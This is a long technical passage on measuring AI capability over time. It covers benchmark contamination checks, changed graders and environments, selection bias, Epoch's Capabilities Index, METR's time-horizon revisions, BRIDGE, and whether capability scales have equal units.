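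The obvious DIF test for leaks compares models trained before a benchmark came out with models trained after it. Xiao and Cheng (2026) tried this in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, but the test failed because they had too few suitable older models. In one set of 12 models, 9 of 11 benchmarks had no model trained before the benchmark came out. In a larger set, the few older models were so much weaker than the newer ones that the estimated effect changed sign depending on the averaging method.

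One study compared each model's accuracy on the original items with its accuracy on paraphrases. A model that has memorised the wording should do better on the originals. Paraphrasing can also change an item's difficulty, and on HellaSwag it lowered accuracy by about 21 points even for clean models, which had not trained on the test items. The study therefore subtracted a clean model's gap from each model's gap. It calibrated the method on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test items. These showed a corrected gap of 18.7 points, and models trained only on legitimate practice material showed −1.2. The method missed models trained on the paraphrases, but a comparison with newly written items detected them.

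Among 47 public models, rankings on the original and paraphrased items had a correlation of 0.997. A model had a clear advantage over its peers on the original wording, judged against both the paraphrases and the new items, in only 3 of 188 combinations of model and benchmark. This is more reassuring for choosing between those models, most of which date from 2023 and 2024, than for measuring progress. Xiao and Cheng note that their method cannot detect contamination that all models share. If a benchmark leaks into every new model's training data to the same degree, the new models stay in the same order but all appear to have gained on the old ones.

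#### Changed environments

Epoch AI upgraded its tools, environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, and scores rose significantly. It re-ran key models and removed the older results from its default graph. Without the reruns, readers would have mistaken the rise for progress in the models released that month.

Small details of a test environment can reveal the answers. Each SWE-bench task comes with a copy of a program's code, and the later history of that code contains the human solution. Epoch deletes this history and blocks network access. If the history were present in one round of testing and removed in the next, the same items would become harder even though their text had not changed. An item's difficulty depends partly on the conditions in which people or models attempt it, as with NAEP's reading questions in 1986.

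#### Broken items later repaired

Epoch leaves out 16 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks because they do not run reliably on its systems. OpenAI reported GPT-5's score on 477 tasks, and Anthropic reported Claude 3.7 Sonnet's on 489, although Anthropic later fixed the remaining tasks and used all 500. Leaving out Epoch's 16 tasks has a small effect on scores. The difference could reach 3.2 points only if a model passed every other task and failed all 16, and some model has solved at least 11 of them.

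Larger repairs could move scores much more. OpenAI's audit found about 82 flawed tasks. If a model failed them all before a repair and passed 80% afterwards, its score would rise by 13 points. Each repaired item would have a large displacement towards "easier", just like a leaked one. The tester can tell them apart by running the old model again, because it too should do better on a repaired item. A repaired item is in effect a new item, so the tester should estimate its difficulty afresh and stop using it as an anchor. For the same reason, two models' scores are comparable only on the tasks that both took in the same version.

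#### Changed graders

A change of automated grader is easy to miss, particularly if the company that hosts the grading model updates it under the same name. Testers can correct for the change by keeping the previously tested model's full answers and scoring them again with the new grader. Suppose last year's grader passed 120 of model A's 200 answers (60%), and this year's grader passes 60% of model B's answers. The tester gives A's stored answers to the new grader, which passes only 100 (50%). By the new grader's standard, B is 0.41 logits better than A, although their published scores are identical.

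The tester should also look at which verdicts changed. The drop of 20 might consist of 28 answers that went from pass to fail and 8 that went from fail to pass. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, since an AI grader can judge the same answer differently each time. Grading the stored answers twice with the new grader shows how many reversals to expect by chance. If most of the reversals are on a few items, the tester should stop using those items as anchors, but the others may still be sound.

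If the old grader is still available, it should grade B's answers too, because regrading only A's answers does not reveal a bias that affects only B's, such as a preference for the longer answers that newer models might write. If the old grader passes 70% of B's answers, B's gain over A is 0.44 logits, close to the 0.41 found with the new grader, so the choice of grader hardly matters. If it passes only 60%, the old grader shows no gain, and people will have to grade a sample of both models' answers to determine whether the gain is real.

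Some graders, such as EverydayBench's, check answers against live information on the web. When the same answers are regraded, their scores can change because either the grader or the web has changed. Using the same saved copy of the web pages each time rules out the second cause.

### Items kept because an earlier model failed them

An anchor can also mislead because of how it was chosen. Suppose model A has an even chance of passing each item in a pool of 200. The tester runs it once, drops the 100 or so items it passes, and keeps the rest as a new benchmark meant to be harder. A's stored score on this benchmark is 0%, but a second model of the same ability would score about 50%, and so would A if it ran again. The items are no harder than the ones the tester dropped. A failed them by chance, so its score would rise on a second run, an effect called regression to the mean.

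Real pools contain items of different difficulty, which makes the false gain smaller. If A passes half the pool 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, about 10% of the items it fails are easy and 90% are hard. A model with the same pass rates then scores 18% on those items. Keeping only the items that A failed four times in a row removes nearly all the easy ones, but the second model still scores 10%, while A's stored score is zero.

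Several well-known benchmarks use filters of this kind. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, rejected submissions that leading models answered correctly. HellaSwag's wrong answers are machine-written sentence endings, selected because they fooled the language models of the time. Terminal-Bench 4.0 used a milder filter, dropping tasks that current models always solve. OpenAI also selected the 138 tasks it audited, but with 64 runs per task, luck played little part. Because the tasks were selected, the 59.4% rate of flaws applies only to them, and the audit could easily have missed tests that are too lenient, since o3 would have passed them.

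To remove the false gain, the tester runs the old model again on the selected items and uses only the new result. In the first example, A's score rises from 0% to about 50%. If a new model scores 60%, its gain is 0.41 logits, whereas comparing it with the stored score would have suggested a rise from 0% to 60%. Excess Separability warns of the same problem in its own test for leaks, which compares accuracy on the items a model seems most and least likely to have seen. Using the same results to sort the items and to measure accuracy creates a gap even without a leak, so the paper measures accuracy on items held back from the sorting.

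Rerunning A removes the effect of luck but not of A's particular weaknesses. Suppose A always solves algebra problems and always fails geometry, while an equally able model C does the reverse. A filter based on A's failures leaves only geometry, so A scores 0% however often it runs, and C scores 100%. The selected items have DIF against A, and rerunning A will not reveal this if A is the only old model in the panel. Running old models from other developers would help, because they should do better than A on the filtered items if the problem is specific to A. For measuring change, filtering with models outside the comparison is safer, as is keeping a random sample of the unfiltered items and running both models on it.

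## Long-run capability scales and what happens when they are revised

Epoch AI and METR each publish a capability scale that has to last for years, even though the tests behind it go out of date. Epoch links models through the benchmarks they have in common, and METR uses the time people need for each task. Both organisations have revised their scales since 2025, and the revisions show how far a model's position can move when the model stays the same.

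### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) turns a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI uses the two-parameter formula, with a whole benchmark in place of an item:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

The slope corresponds to discrimination. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model's capability has to rise by about 35 points for its score to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but by only about 13 points on ARC-AGI.

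No model has been tested on every benchmark, so the scale depends on models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one. These models link the two benchmarks, as reference models do. Researchers can then use the fit to compare an early model with a recent one, even if no benchmark was run on both.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) set out the original method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (this is Anson Ho of Epoch, not the NAEP researcher). They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, and left out any model with three scores or fewer. They estimated the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes by minimising the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on large values. To fix the zero and the unit, they gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale GPT-4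 was at 1.60, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

The published index is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. With the 2025 figures, that puts GPT-4 at 125. But the paper also lists an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 1.97 before rescaling, and setting that version to 130 would put GPT-4 at 119. Anyone who uses a model as an anchor therefore needs to record its exact version.

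Epoch now uses a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best one. The new fit also treats noise more realistically. If scores on a benchmark typically scatter by 10 points around an expected 50%, it allows for a scatter of only about 4 points around an expected 95%. Least squares gives a 5-point miss the same weight in both places. A stricter entry rule now requires each model to have at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

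The two anchor models have no uncertainty on this scale because Epoch sets them to 130 and 150 in every plausible solution. This is legitimate, since the scale has no natural zero or unit, but any error in the estimated gap between the anchors causes errors in the other models' scores, which grow with distance from the anchors. A model at 170 is 40 points above the lower anchor, so if the estimated gap were wrong by 5%, the model's score would be wrong by about 2 points.

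### Weak points of the index

The fit uses only average scores because many benchmarks have no results for single items. For MMLU, Ho and colleagues entered each model's accuracy over roughly 16,000 questions. So none of the checks for leaked or repaired items can be run inside the index. If leaks raise a new model's score from 50% to 55% on benchmarks with a slope of 0.1, its estimated capability will be 2 points too high.

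Using whole-benchmark scores also makes the result depend on how people group questions into benchmarks. Suppose a model's mathematics benchmark implies a capability of 150 and its coding benchmark implies 160. With equal slopes and noise, the fit estimates the model's capability at 155. If someone splits the coding benchmark into two similar halves, the fit counts each half as a full benchmark and raises the estimate to about 157, although the model has answered no new questions. The uncertainty would also shrink by nearly a fifth, because the formula treats the halves as independent evidence. Giving less weight to similar benchmarks, as Lin and Lin did, would reduce both effects.

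New benchmarks cause a different problem. Ho and colleagues think their fit somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest ones, on which few models do well. Suppose the best model has a capability of 150 and scores 2% on a new benchmark. The benchmark's difficulty is about 170 if the slope is 0.2, and about 189 if the slope is 0.1. We can't tell which slope is right from scores near zero. Once some models score 30% or 60%, the difficulty estimate improves, and the capability estimates of the models that took the benchmark may also change a little.

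Epoch AI fits all the data jointly, so a model's score can change even if nobody has retested it. Epoch says it may also revisit the two anchor values. Suppose a model scored 160 in June and its successor enters at 165 in November, but the November fit moves the older model to 162. The gain is 3 points, not 5. Anyone quoting a gain should take both scores from the same edition of the index and give that edition's date.

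Some scores also come from developers, who may publish only the flattering ones. Epoch reduces this bias by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards. It cannot fully correct for developers tuning their models to particular benchmarks. Epoch sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more, which would make those models look closer to proprietary ones than they are.

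### More than one ability

The index describes each model with a single number, which works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for 81% of the variation on average, but its errors have a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and several did worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues also cite an analysis of nearly the same data by Greg Burnham, who found that two components explained most of the variation. The first was close to the index. The second, which Burnham called "Claudiness", separated models that are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics from the rest.

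The problem is worse for a scale that includes people. Most people find ARC-AGI's abstract puzzles easy and do little better than chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. No single score can rank people and models correctly on both tests.

The mix of benchmarks shifts between rounds, which can distort measures of change. Suppose a new model is 2 points better than its predecessor at mathematics and 10 points better at coding, and the predecessor was equally good at both. If three of the new model's four benchmarks test coding and the other tests mathematics, its gain is 8 points. With the proportions reversed, it is 4. Over several years the mix has moved from short questions towards long agent tasks, so a gain from 2022 to 2026 combines abilities in proportions that nobody chose. The moving window suggested for NAEP suits the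 index because models released a year or two apart have usually been tested on many of the same benchmarks. Comparing them is therefore more meaningful than comparing the earliest models with the latest.

Epoch publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model qualifies for one if it scores between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in that field. In Epoch's example, a model has a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155, because it does worse on everything else. Anyone claiming that a model has become better at coding should use the software index, since the general index could rise because of improvements in other fields.

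### METR's time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025. The chance that a model completes a task is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (ln(horizon) − ln(task time))))

where the task time is how long a skilled person takes. The logarithm of the horizon is the model's ability, and the logarithm of the task time is the task's difficulty. Take a model with a horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.6. It should complete two-hour tasks 50% of the time, one-hour tasks 60% of the time and eight-hour tasks 30% of the time. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is the ordinary horizon multiplied by (1/4)^(1/slope). For this model it is only 12 minutes.

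METR fits a slope for each AI model, whereas the two-parameter model fits a discrimination for each item. Because the task difficulties come from human completion times, METR can fit each AI model separately, and adding a new one doesn't change the horizons of the old ones.

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity who have about five years of experience on average. They generally get the same instructions as the AI agents, and METR takes the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts. They start without background knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is closer to what a new hire could do in two hours than to what someone who knows the code could do.

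Tasks of the same length still differ a lot in difficulty. GPT-5's horizon was originally estimated at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The January 2026 revision

METR revised the scale in January 2026. It expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. It also replaced its own testing software, Vivaria, with Inspect, an open-source system from AISI.

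METR re-ran 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. It left out the rest because they were no longer available, would have needed a substantially different scaffold (GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5), or had been too far behind the best models at release to affect the trend. The re-run lowered the estimated time horizons of weaker models and raised those of stronger ones. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 had its estimate fall by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and the March 2023 version's fell by 35%. GPT-5's estimate rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose by 11%.

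As a result, the doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the apparent growth in horizons rose from 4.6-fold a year to 6.9-fold. The models were mostly the same, and none of them had changed. Someone who compared the figures published in 2025 and 2026 could have mistaken the revision for an acceleration. The 27% wider spread found when equating the two versions accounts for the change almost exactly, since 165 divided by 1.27 is 130.

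The revision hardly changed the estimated doubling time for the whole period since 2019, which went from 196 days to 197. But this is partly because METR had to reuse the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

### Tasks, software and noise

The tasks and the software changed together, as NAEP's procedures did in 1986. Unlike NAEP, METR could still run three of the models in all four combinations of old and new tasks and software. The table shows each model's horizon in minutes.

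| | Old tasks, old software | Old tasks, new software | New tasks, old software | New tasks, new software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

The effect of each change depends on which is applied first. For o3, the new tasks raise the horizon by 23% under the old software and by 53% under the new. The new software lowers it by 17% on the old tasks and raises it by 3% on the new ones. Averaging the two orders on the logarithmic scale gives a 37% rise from the tasks and an 8% fall from the software, which combine to give the total rise of 27%. For GPT-4o, the same calculation gives a 26% fall from each change, although the horizons in minutes are rounded. METR concludes that the software accounts for a relatively small share of the changes, which fits o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet better than GPT-4o.

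Noise explains some of the rest. On the old tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose 34%, from 122 minutes with the old software to 164 with the new, but its task scores did not differ significantly. A one-third change in one model's horizon may therefore mean very little. METR's published confidence intervals are too wide for judging such a change, because they include the variation from drawing a new set of tasks, and both runs used the same tasks.

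METR did not include either version of GPT-4 in this comparison, although they had the largest falls and did much to steepen the trend. It had run the March 2023 version on the new tasks with the old software before the model was withdrawn, so the new software can't explain that model's 35% fall. The remaining possible explanations are the change in tasks and noise. METR has no such run for the November 2023 version, which had a 57% fall. A tester who plans a revision should include the weakest models in the four-way comparison, because they affect the slope of the trend as much as the strongest ones do.

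The falls may also look larger than they were. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used METR's data on 26 models to estimate each task's difficulty from the models' successes and failures, then compared it with the time the task takes people. Difficulty rises with human time over most of the range, but barely changes between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes people 20 minutes is hardly more difficult for a model than one that takes them 4. All the GPT-4 figures lie in that range, where a slight change in a model's success rate can move its time horizon a long way.

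### The shape of the curve

In March 2026 METR studied how much its results depended on the statistical method. The study began with a mistake in the software, which had been penalising steep slopes and so made every curve slightly too shallow. Correcting this lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%.

The slope affects estimates for strong models most, because the suite has few tasks long enough for them to fail. Suppose a model completes 75% of four-hour tasks, and the suite contains nothing longer. The tester has to extend the curve to estimate the task length at which the model would succeed 50% of the time. That length is 12 hours with a slope of 1 and about 25 hours with a slope of 0.6.

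Results on very short tasks can change the estimate for very long ones. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model in the study, had a horizon of 12 hours. It occasionally failed tasks that should have been trivial, and those failures made the fitted curve shallower. When METR replaced the model's results on all tasks under 15 minutes with successes, its horizon dropped to 9 hours, even though its record was now strictly better. METR (2026) had noted in January that the 80% horizon has a similar flaw, in that it can fall when a model does better on tasks it usually fails.

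METR tried about ten other curves. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The version that best predicted results on task families left out of the fit gave every model the same slope and put Opus 4.6 at a little over 8 hours. Nguyen and Fithian used that version as their baseline and improved on it by letting the curve bend. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

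A few tasks can affect a model's estimated horizon as much as the choice of curve. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. Leaving them out changed most models' horizons by 5% to 10%, but it cut Opus 4.6's by about 40%, from 12 hours to just over 7. The main cause was RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks, all public. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation. Opus 4.6 is also good at similar optimisation problems elsewhere, so its high scores may well reflect real ability.

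METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of method, often a factor of two in either direction. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. When METR added a stronger model in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

### The longer tasks of November 2026

METR responded by adding longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results for public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. The January revision alone shortened the doubling time by 34 days, and the tasks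 have now changed again, so comparing a doubling time from the new suite with January's 131 days would not show whether progress has sped up or slowed down.

The update also covers work that is hard to score, and Newsroom America describes two examples. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Claudiness poses the same difficulty for Epoch's index, since a model can be far ahead on one kind of work and behind on another. If a later version of the time horizon included more open-ended tasks alongside the checkable ones, horizons could fall without any model getting worse. Reporting results separately for the two kinds of task avoids this.

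### Errors in the human times

The accuracy of METR's scale depends on its task times, many of which are estimates. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the tasks rely on an expert's estimate. In January, METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

The March study estimated that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of 3 of a task's true time, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of 4. These errors bias the top of the scale upward, because the tasks with the longest recorded times include a disproportionate number whose times came out too long by chance. METR's rough correction lowers the horizons of the best models by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

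*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026) is an outside reanalysis that carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results. This widened the confidence intervals for horizons by 14%. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because people who gave up would presumably have needed longer than those who finished. This change is in the opposite direction to METR's correction. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

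The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. It is more stable because an error that changes all task times by the same factor cancels out. If every task takes half as long as METR recorded, horizons of one hour and eight hours become 30 minutes and four hours, and the second is still three doublings above the first.

An error that grows with task length would not cancel. ErnestScribbler pointed out that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would cause such an error, but the public data could not test this. Suppose typical professionals were timed on the one-hour tasks, while an expert took 8 hours on a task that would take a typical professional 16. A model that progressed from the one-hour tasks to the expert's task would appear to have made three doublings, but measured by typical professionals' times it would have made four. If this took a year,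 the true doubling time would be three months instead of four, and METR's trend would understate the progress. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check. Having the same people attempt both short and long tasks would also test this.

### What each scale holds fixed

| | Epoch's index | METR's time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | The positions of two models | The human time for each task |
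| Estimated from results | All other capabilities, and each benchmark's difficulty and slope | Each model's horizon and slope |
| Effect of adding a model | Older models may shift | None on older models |
| Needed to add new tests | Models that have taken both old and new tests | Human times for the new tasks |
| Most serious hidden error | New models have seen the benchmarks | Human time stops matching difficulty for models |

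Epoch can use almost any benchmark with scores between 0 and 1, so its index covers many more kinds of test and can take in a new one with little work. But Nguyen and Fithian point out that the index is harder to interpret. A horizon of two hours has a meaning outside the scale, whereas an index of 150 only places a model relative to others. METR needs human timings to give its horizon that meaning, and these become slow and expensive to collect when models have to be tested on longer tasks.

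The two approaches also differ in how errors can be corrected. If a benchmark turns out to be faulty, Epoch can remove it and refit everything, and the other benchmarks still place the models on a common scale. If METR's times for long tasks are wrong, more results from AI models will not correct them. But METR runs its models under fairly uniform conditions and can repeat a run after a change, while much of Epoch's data comes from outside testers who used different scaffolds.

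Outside software, the time a task takes humans is also a poorer guide to how hard it is for models. Nguyen and Fithian cite two studies, one of video understanding and one of a broad range of economically useful tasks, in which human time did not predict models' success well. Epoch's approach is safer in those fields because it estimates difficulty from the models' own results.

### BRIDGE

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, combine the two approaches. They fitted a two-parameter item response model to individual tasks from METR's original suite and four other benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and the cybersecurity test Cybench. This gave every task a difficulty based only on which models passed it. Then they used METR's 170 timed tasks to convert difficulty into human time:

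ln(human time) = slope × difficulty + intercept

Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time, so a task two units harder than a 10-minute task should take a person about 51 minutes. With this line, they could estimate how long people would need for tasks nobody had timed. They could also express a model's ability as a time horizon, which they found was doubling about every six months.

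The method needs less human labour than METR's and has more meaningful units than Epoch's. It works on single tasks, unlike the linear conversion that Ho and colleagues fitted between their capability scores and time horizons. The line accounts for 81% of the variation in METR's task times, but its errors for single tasks are still large. If the natural logarithms of the times have a standard deviation of 2.5, which is plausible for tasks that range from seconds to many hours, a typical error is a factor of 3. The line is least reliable between 2 and 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch.

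The doubling time that Liu and colleagues regard as independent support for METR's trend is only partly independent, because METR's human times set BRIDGE's conversion. If METR timed stronger people on harder tasks, BRIDGE would carry the same bias into benchmarks where METR never timed anyone.

Inferring human time from models' results adds another risk. If a benchmark leaks and its tasks become two units easier for models, BRIDGE's estimate of how long people need for them will fall to about a fifth of what it was. METR's measured times would not change. Timing people on even twenty or thirty tasks from each new benchmark would show whether the conversion still holds, and would take far less work than timing every task.

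## Decide whether the size of a gain means anything

A sound link can show that model B is better than model A, but not that B's gain was twice as large as its predecessor's or that progress is speeding up. Those claims compare the sizes of gains, so they need an interval scale, on which equal differences in number stand for equal differences in the thing measured. Celsius is an interval scale for temperature. Claiming that one model is "twice as able" as another would also require a true zero, which Celsius and the logit scale both lack.

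Take three models, released a year apart, with abilities of 1, 2 and 3 logits. Progress looks steady. Now replace each ability with its exponential: 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1. The gains are 4.7 and 12.7, so progress seems to accelerate. The models' answers give no reason to prefer either scale. If the tester converts the item difficulties in the same way, the Rasch formula becomes

p = new ability / (new ability + new difficulty)

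Both formulas give success rates of 27%, 50% and 73% on an item of difficulty 2 (7.4 on the new scale), and they agree on every other item too. If we instead take logarithms of the original abilities, we get 0, 0.69 and 1.10, and progress seems to slow down.

Only a nonlinear change to the scale alters how gains compare. Moving the zero or changing the unit, as a tester does when linking two rounds, multiplies every gain by the same number, so the gains' relative sizes stay the same.

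### One trend on two scales

Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between their capability scores and the logarithm of METR's time horizons. They used about 60% of the models that had both figures and kept the rest to check the fit. In minutes, the result is

time horizon = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

| Model | Capability | Gain | Converted horizon | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | | 4 minutes | |
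| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 0.49 | 23 minutes | 19 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 0.56 | 181 minutes | 158 minutes |

The gain from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 is 14% larger than the previous gain when measured in capability units, and about eight times as large when measured in minutes.

The best models' capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. According to the formula, this multiplies the horizon by 7.6 each year, so it doubles about every four months. The straight line on one graph and the exponential on the other describe the same trend. Someone who cites the index as evidence of steady progress and someone who cites time horizons as evidence of explosive progress may therefore agree about the models. The formula accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithms, so the true relationship could still be slightly curved.

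Anyone who claims acceleration therefore has to state the scale. A horizon that doubles every four months accelerates when measured in minutes, but grows at a constant rate on a logarithmic scale. Epoch looks for a speed-up in the logarithm of the horizon, so in its tests "faster" means a shorter doubling time.

### Lewis's case against equal units

In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that no current scale of AI capability has equal units. In Epoch's index, the units depend on the curve used to convert benchmark scores into capability. Suppose three models score 50%, 88% and 98% on a benchmark with a slope of 1. Under the logistic curve that Epoch uses, the gains from each model to the next are 2.0 and 1.9 units. Under a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, the second gain is only about a quarter of the first. Lewis notes that Ho and colleagues tried both and found that they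 fit about equally well, with the logistic curve explaining 86.4% of the variation and the straight line 86.8%.

Lewis does not think this matters much for the overall picture. The index correlates at about 0.97 with a plain ranking of the models, so most reasonable curves would produce similar graphs. It matters more when people compare particular gains. In the 2025 fit, GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 was perhaps double GPT-4's lead over GPT-3, but many users had felt that the earlier jump was larger. Ho and colleagues suggested that the many releases in between had made the later jump feel smaller, or that the early data were too sparse. Lewis thinks the relative sizes come mainly from the modelling assumptions, in which case they need not match users' impressions.

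A more serious problem is that people design benchmarks around current models. Suppose each new model raises the top score on the newest benchmark from 20% to 80%. The models may be improving by equal steps, or by shrinking steps if each benchmark separates models over a narrower range of ability than the last. An item response model can distinguish these cases only by assuming that the curve relating score to ability is the same for every benchmark, apart from a shift and a stretch. Lewis doubts this, because real benchmarks resemble the logistic curve to varying degrees. Without that assumption, we can only rank the models from the data.

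Equal gains on a test might not be equal gains in the ability that people care about. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but the scores don't show that they are 50% better.

Lewis thinks METR's time horizon has the same problem, even though it has a true zero and a familiar unit. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If capability were proportional to minutes, that one update would have added more capability than all previous AI progress. On the 80% horizon, it would have added about 40% as much as everything before it. Lewis suggests that the horizon's exponential growth comes from the human times used to rate the tasks, because each step up in difficulty multiplies the time a person needs. METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as the hired professionals on tasks taken from METR's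 code, but few people would say they were ten times as capable.

### What can still be said

Supporters of the Rasch model defend logits by pointing out that a gain of one logit multiplies the odds of success by 2.7 on every item, wherever the test-taker starts. On the exponential scale, a gain of one unit multiplies the odds by 1.37 for a model at 2.7 but by only 1.14 for a model at 7.4. This is a reason to prefer logits, even though both scales predict the same answers.

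The reply works only if all the items have the same discrimination, which is rare. A tester could discard the items that don't fit, but the scale would then describe only the ones that remain. Lewis accepts that a Rasch scale has equal units of success on test questions but denies that these are equal units of mathematical or coding ability. Lewis also discusses a puzzle from Joel Michell, a critic of psychometrics. If every item separated test-takers perfectly, everyone whose ability exceeded an item's difficulty would pass it and everyone else would fail. The results would show only the order of the test-takers, so improving the items would have removed the equal units. Lewis is not sure this objection is decisive, because an item whose pass rate rises gradually with ability gives more information than one with a sharp threshold.

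Practical yardsticks avoid part of the problem. "The horizon rose from 293 to 719 minutes" is a claim about the length of tasks, so it can be true whatever the right scale of capability is. Concluding from it that the model is two and a half times as capable is doubtful. Lewis considers money the least bad yardstick. What customers will pay for an upgrade shows what it is worth to them, which is all a company needs to know when deciding whether to buy it, but it doesn't show how much more capable the model is.

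Other conclusions hold on any scale that keeps the models in the same order.

| Claim | Does it hold on every such scale? |
|---|---|
| Model B is better than model A | Yes |
| Group Y has a higher median than group X | Yes |
| Group Y has a higher average than group X | Not always |
| Open models reach the level of the best closed models six months later | Yes |
| One developer got from A's level to B's level in half the time another took | Yes |
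| B gained twice as much as A | No |
| Progress sped up over the past two years | Not always |

Comparing averages is less safe than it looks, because changing the scale can change which group comes out ahead. If two models in group X have abilities of 0 and 4 and both models in group Y are at 2.5, Y has the higher average, 2.5 to 2. On the exponential scale, X has the higher average, 27.8 to 12.2. The claims about months are safe because time is measured by the calendar, and the test only has to show when one model matched another. Testers can often rephrase claims about speed this way.

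### The same problem in schools

Schools want to know how much pupils learn each year, but a seven-year-old and a ten-year-old can't usefully take the same test. Testing organisations therefore give neighbouring grades some items in common and use them to join the tests into one scale, which psychometricians call a vertical scale. Lewis considers this the closest human parallel to Epoch's index. The choice of method can make pupils seem to learn faster or slower as they get older, and there is little evidence to show which method is right. Epoch also has far less data than a school testing programme.

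In an invented example of what can go wrong, a weaker pupil improves from 1 to 2 logits over one year and a stronger one from 2 to 2.9.

| Scale | Gap at the start | Gap at the end | Who gained more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 1.0 | 0.9 | Weaker pupil |
| Exponential of logits | 4.7 | 10.8 | Stronger pupil |
| Logarithm of logits | 0.69 | 0.37 | Weaker pupil |

Depending on the scale, the gap between the pupils narrows slightly, more than doubles or nearly halves, although their answers are the same in every row. If each pupil represented a school, the choice of scale would also determine which school ranked higher for progress. This matters for any system that ranks teachers by their pupils' gains, especially when some teach mostly strong pupils and others mostly weak ones. On all three scales, both pupils improved, the stronger one stayed ahead, and the weaker one ended the year where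 the stronger one had started.

The same thing can happen with two AI developers. If the trailing developer gains slightly more index points than the leader, the gap between them shrinks on the index but may widen in minutes of time horizon.

### Testing whether progress has sped up

A smooth change of scale cannot create or remove a sudden break in a trend. Suppose models improve by 1 logit a year until they reach an ability of 2, then by 2 logits a year. At the moment of the break, the rate also doubles on an exponential scale. But models come out months apart, so testers have to compare average rates over long periods, which depend on the scale. The average rate in the year after the break is double that of the year before in logits, but ten times as high on the exponential scale. Joining two different sets of tests into one scale can also create a false break where they meet.

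Ho and colleagues looked for a breakpoint, a date when the slope of the trend changes. On real data, their method found a 1.95-fold acceleration in 2024, but on simulated data it had an average false alarm rate of 38%. If it raises false alarms that often when the trend is steady, an alarm multiplies the odds of a real acceleration by only about 2.6, even if the method never misses one.

Later analyses by Epoch AI also date the acceleration to 2024. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds a 90% acceleration in Epoch's index in April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's horizons in October 2024. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests eight curves, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fits each curve to the data up to some date, measures how well the curve predicts the next six months, then adds another observation and repeats this. It also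 tries four ways of choosing and spacing the data points, partly because frequent releases can look like faster progress.

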